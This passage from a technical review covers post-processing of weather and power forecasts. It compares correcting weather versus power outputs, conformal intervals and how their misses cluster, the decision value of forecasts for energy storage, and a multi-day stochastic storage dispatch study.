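Haiden found that the AIFS ensemble had a CRPS up to 15% lower than the IFS ensemble for 2 m temperature at stations. The test covered only that variable and part of one year, and ECMWF replaced both ensembles after the test, on 12 May 2026.

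### Correcting the weather or the power

A user can correct the weather forecast before it enters the power model, correct the resulting power forecast, or do both. Phipps, Lerch and colleagues (2020) compared these options in *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*, using EMOS refitted every day to the previous 40 days. They trained their power models on reanalysed weather and then ran every member of ECMWF's ensemble through them. The table shows the CRPS 24 hours ahead for one of these models, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

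| CRPS (MW) | No correction | Weather only | Power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German onshore wind farm (simulated output) | 5.84 | 5.83 | 5.38 | 5.70 |
| German offshore wind farm (simulated output) | 25.5 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Swedish price zone 3 | 88.1 | 91.2 | 58.9 | 57.2 |
| Swedish price zone 4 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

Correcting the power forecast lowered the error in all four cases. Correcting only the weather forecast made little difference in most cases and increased the error for zone 3. Correcting the power forecast, which is the last step, can remove errors that come from both the weather forecast and the power model, while correcting only the weather leaves the power model's errors in place. If the two sets of errors had been partly cancelling, the total error then increases.

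The 33% improvement in zone 3 probably overstates what most users would gain. Phipps and colleagues trained the power models on data from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on 2018 and 2019 without adjusting for new turbines. A correction refitted every day would pick up any growth in capacity, and that part of the gain would have nothing to do with the weather. For the two simulated farms, whose capacity is fixed, the gains across lead times were typically 5–15%.

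*Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* reports gains of similar size for solar power. The study ran 51 IFS members through detailed models of seven Hungarian solar plants and corrected the next-day power forecasts with seven methods, all trained on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested on data from 2023. The CRPS fell by 11% with basic EMOS and by 15% with the best neural network, so correcting the forecasts at all mattered more than the choice of method.

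The correction improved the probabilities more than the single best estimate, whose RMSE fell by only 5%. The raw ensemble was too confident and predicted too much power. The correction reduced the part of the CRPS that measures these faults from 7.6% to 0.4% of average daytime output. But the corrected forecasts also distinguished less clearly between sunny and dull periods, which cancelled more than half of that gain.

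Both experiments stop at one or two days ahead. The best evidence for longer lead times is the British demand study, in which correcting the weather forecasts helped much less at day 6 than at day 1. Correcting the power forecasts would probably also help less at longer lead times.

Correcting the weather forecast is still the practical choice for a new plant, which has no past output to fit. Where output data exist, it is better to correct the power forecast first and then test whether also correcting the weather forecast improves the result.

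### Conformal intervals

A conformal interval is a range around a single forecast, with a width based on past errors. It requires neither an ensemble nor an assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In the simplest version, the user takes the absolute errors of past forecasts with the same lead time and sorts them from smallest to largest. With n past errors, the half-width of a 90% interval is the error at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.

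With 730 past forecasts, a 90% range extends above and below the new forecast by the 658th smallest absolute error. If that error is 2 K, a forecast of 10 °C becomes a range of 8 to 12 °C. Such ranges contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, provided that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Weather forecast errors are not exchangeable because they change with the season and with model upgrades.

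Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the interval as results come in. In one version that Mariya tested, a miss lowers the allowed miss rate by 1.8 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.2 points, so nine hits cancel one miss. At day 6 the adjustment is always late, because a user has to wait six days to learn whether an interval contained the observed value.

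Mariya compared eight ways of building intervals for global 2 m temperature, setting the intervals with errors from 2017 and 2018 and testing them on forecasts from 2019 to 2021. The forecasts came from the IFS and from a small neural network that was no better than climatology by day 5. For the network, simple intervals based on a normal distribution scored almost the same as conformal ones, so the main advantage of the conformal method is its weaker assumptions rather than narrower intervals.

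Separate intervals for each season helped more. For the IFS at lead times of 3 to 10 days, they gave a 4–5% improvement in a score that combines interval width with a penalty for observations outside the interval.

### Intervals that fail together

With the standard conformal method applied to each grid cell, the IFS intervals contained the truth 88–91% of the time in every test year, at lead times of one to ten days. But the misses clustered on particular days. Mariya measured this by dividing the day-to-day variance in the share of the globe where the intervals contained the truth by the variance that independent cells would produce. This index equals 1 when there is no clustering.

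| Lead time | Neural network | IFS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 1 day | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 2 days | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 days | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 days | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 7 days | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 10 days | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Clustering grows with lead time for the neural network but is weakest at day 3 for the IFS. The IFS index rises from day 3 to day 10 by much more than the sampling uncertainty, but its value at 6 hours could be anywhere between about 3 and 14. The index changes little between days 1 and 5, the range most relevant here.

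These values have a small effect on the global average. If the cells were independent, the share covered would vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and an index of 4.2 raises this to 1.5 points. Sites in one region share much more of their weather, so their intervals are more likely to miss the actual value at the same time. An operator who needs a 90% range for the total output of 20 wind farms should therefore calculate it from past errors in the total, because adding up 20 separate ranges does not give a 90% range.

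Misses also tended to repeat. When the neural network's interval missed in a cell, it missed there again the next day 20% of the time at a one-day lead and 39% of the time at a five-day lead. With the days in random order, both figures were about 11%. Someone who relies on the intervals for a whole week should therefore expect misses to come in runs.

Mariya tried to predict which days would have large forecast errors, using the season and errors that were already known. For the IFS, these explained 62% of the variation in overall error size at day 1 but only 6% at day 5. Part of the day 1 figure may come from a lasting difference between ECMWF's analysis and ERA5. ECMWF's spread tests show the opposite pattern, with the ensemble more informative about the error at day 6 than at day 1. The width of the intervals for days 5 and 6 should therefore vary with the ensemble spread, while recent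 errors are more useful for setting tomorrow's interval.

### When a forecast changes a decision

A forecast has practical value only if it leads to a different decision from the one climatology would suggest. Suppose an operator can use 1 MWh of stored energy today, which saves €100 of gas, or keep it for a possible shortage, when it would be worth €300. If no shortage comes, wind refills the store and the kept energy is worth nothing. Keeping it pays if the chance of a shortage, p, satisfies

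300p > 100, so p > 1/3

Suppose shortages occur on the calmest 20% of days. Climatology always gives a 20% chance of shortage, so an operator with no other information would use the energy today. A forecast of 30% doesn't change that decision, but a forecast of 40% does.

The table shows how often this happens if winds are normally distributed and the probabilities are correct. It uses the correlations given earlier for the 850 hPa wind forecasts.

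| When the possible shortage is | Correlation of the forecast | Days on which keeping the energy pays | Average gain per MWh over always using it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day away | 0.96 | 23% | €31 |
| 6 days away | 0.70 | 22% | €14 |
| 10 days away | 0.34 | 10% | €2 |
| Any time away, perfect forecast | 1 | 20% | €40 |

The day 6 forecast changes the decision about as often as the day 1 forecast, but it is wrong more often, so the gain from using it is less than half as large. At day 10, climatology is almost as useful as the forecast.

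The decision depends as much on the costs as on the forecast. If the energy were worth €3,000 in a shortage, keeping it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a shortage exceeded 1 in 30, so an operator using climatology would always keep it. With a day 6 forecast, the estimated chance could be low enough to use the energy on 25% of days, compared with fewer than 1% with a day 10 forecast.

### Storage planning over several days

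*Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (Göke, 2026) tested the value of longer forecasts in a simulated power system that loosely represents Switzerland, Germany and France. Wind and solar supply 90% of the electricity, with gas plants as backup. Batteries can store up to 4 hours of output at full power, and pumped hydropower can store up to 40 hours. The pumped hydropower represents long-duration storage in general.

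The simulation covers 80 years of artificial weather and demand. Every two days, the operator decides how to use the storage, knowing the next two days perfectly and the days after that only from forecasts. One version of the operator plans with a single forecast, and another chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across a branching set of scenarios.

Göke assumes that forecast error grows logistically towards the error of climatology. The day 1 error comes from real forecasts by European grid operators, and in the main case the error reaches 95% of climatology's after 15 days. The 850 hPa wind forecasts had a day 1 error of 28% of climatology's. Starting from that error, the main case gives 61% at day 6, and a harder case, in which the error reaches 95% after 10 days, gives 77%. The actual error of the wind forecasts at day 6, with the best shrinkage, was between the two at 71%.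 National totals should be somewhat easier to predict than wind at one place.

The results measure gas-fired generation and unserved demand rather than total cost, because estimates of the cost of a power cut range from about €1,500 to €22,940 per MWh. In the main case, planning with a single forecast required 7.1% more gas-fired generation than perfect foresight and left 0.08% of demand unserved. For every 100 TWh of demand, the power cuts alone would cost between €120 million and €1.8 billion.

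When planning with scenarios, the operator met all demand in every case. It also used less gas, mainly because it made room in storage before windy periods and wasted less renewable power.

| Time until error reaches 95% of climatology's | Extra gas-fired generation, single forecast | Extra gas-fired generation, scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| 20 days | 5.7% | 2.1% |

In this test, scenarios based on the less accurate forecasts did better than a single, more accurate forecast. But the comparison probably favours the scenarios. Göke creates them by adding possible errors to the weather that actually follows, so they scatter around the truth, while a real ensemble scatters around an imperfect forecast.

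The operator with a single forecast gained nothing from looking more than 8 days ahead. A shorter plan that gave the energy left in storage a fixed value used about as much gas and left less demand unserved. That value comes from many years of past weather, so it acts as a form of climatology. With scenarios, looking further ahead still helped, but each added day helped less.

The value of the forecasts also depended strongly on the power system. With 85% wind and solar, planning with a single forecast required only 3.1% more gas-fired generation than perfect foresight, and with 70% the difference was marginal. A day 6 forecast is therefore most valuable where stored energy must last through several calm days. It rarely changes what the operator should do today where gas plants can easily cover the shortage or a battery empties and refills every day.
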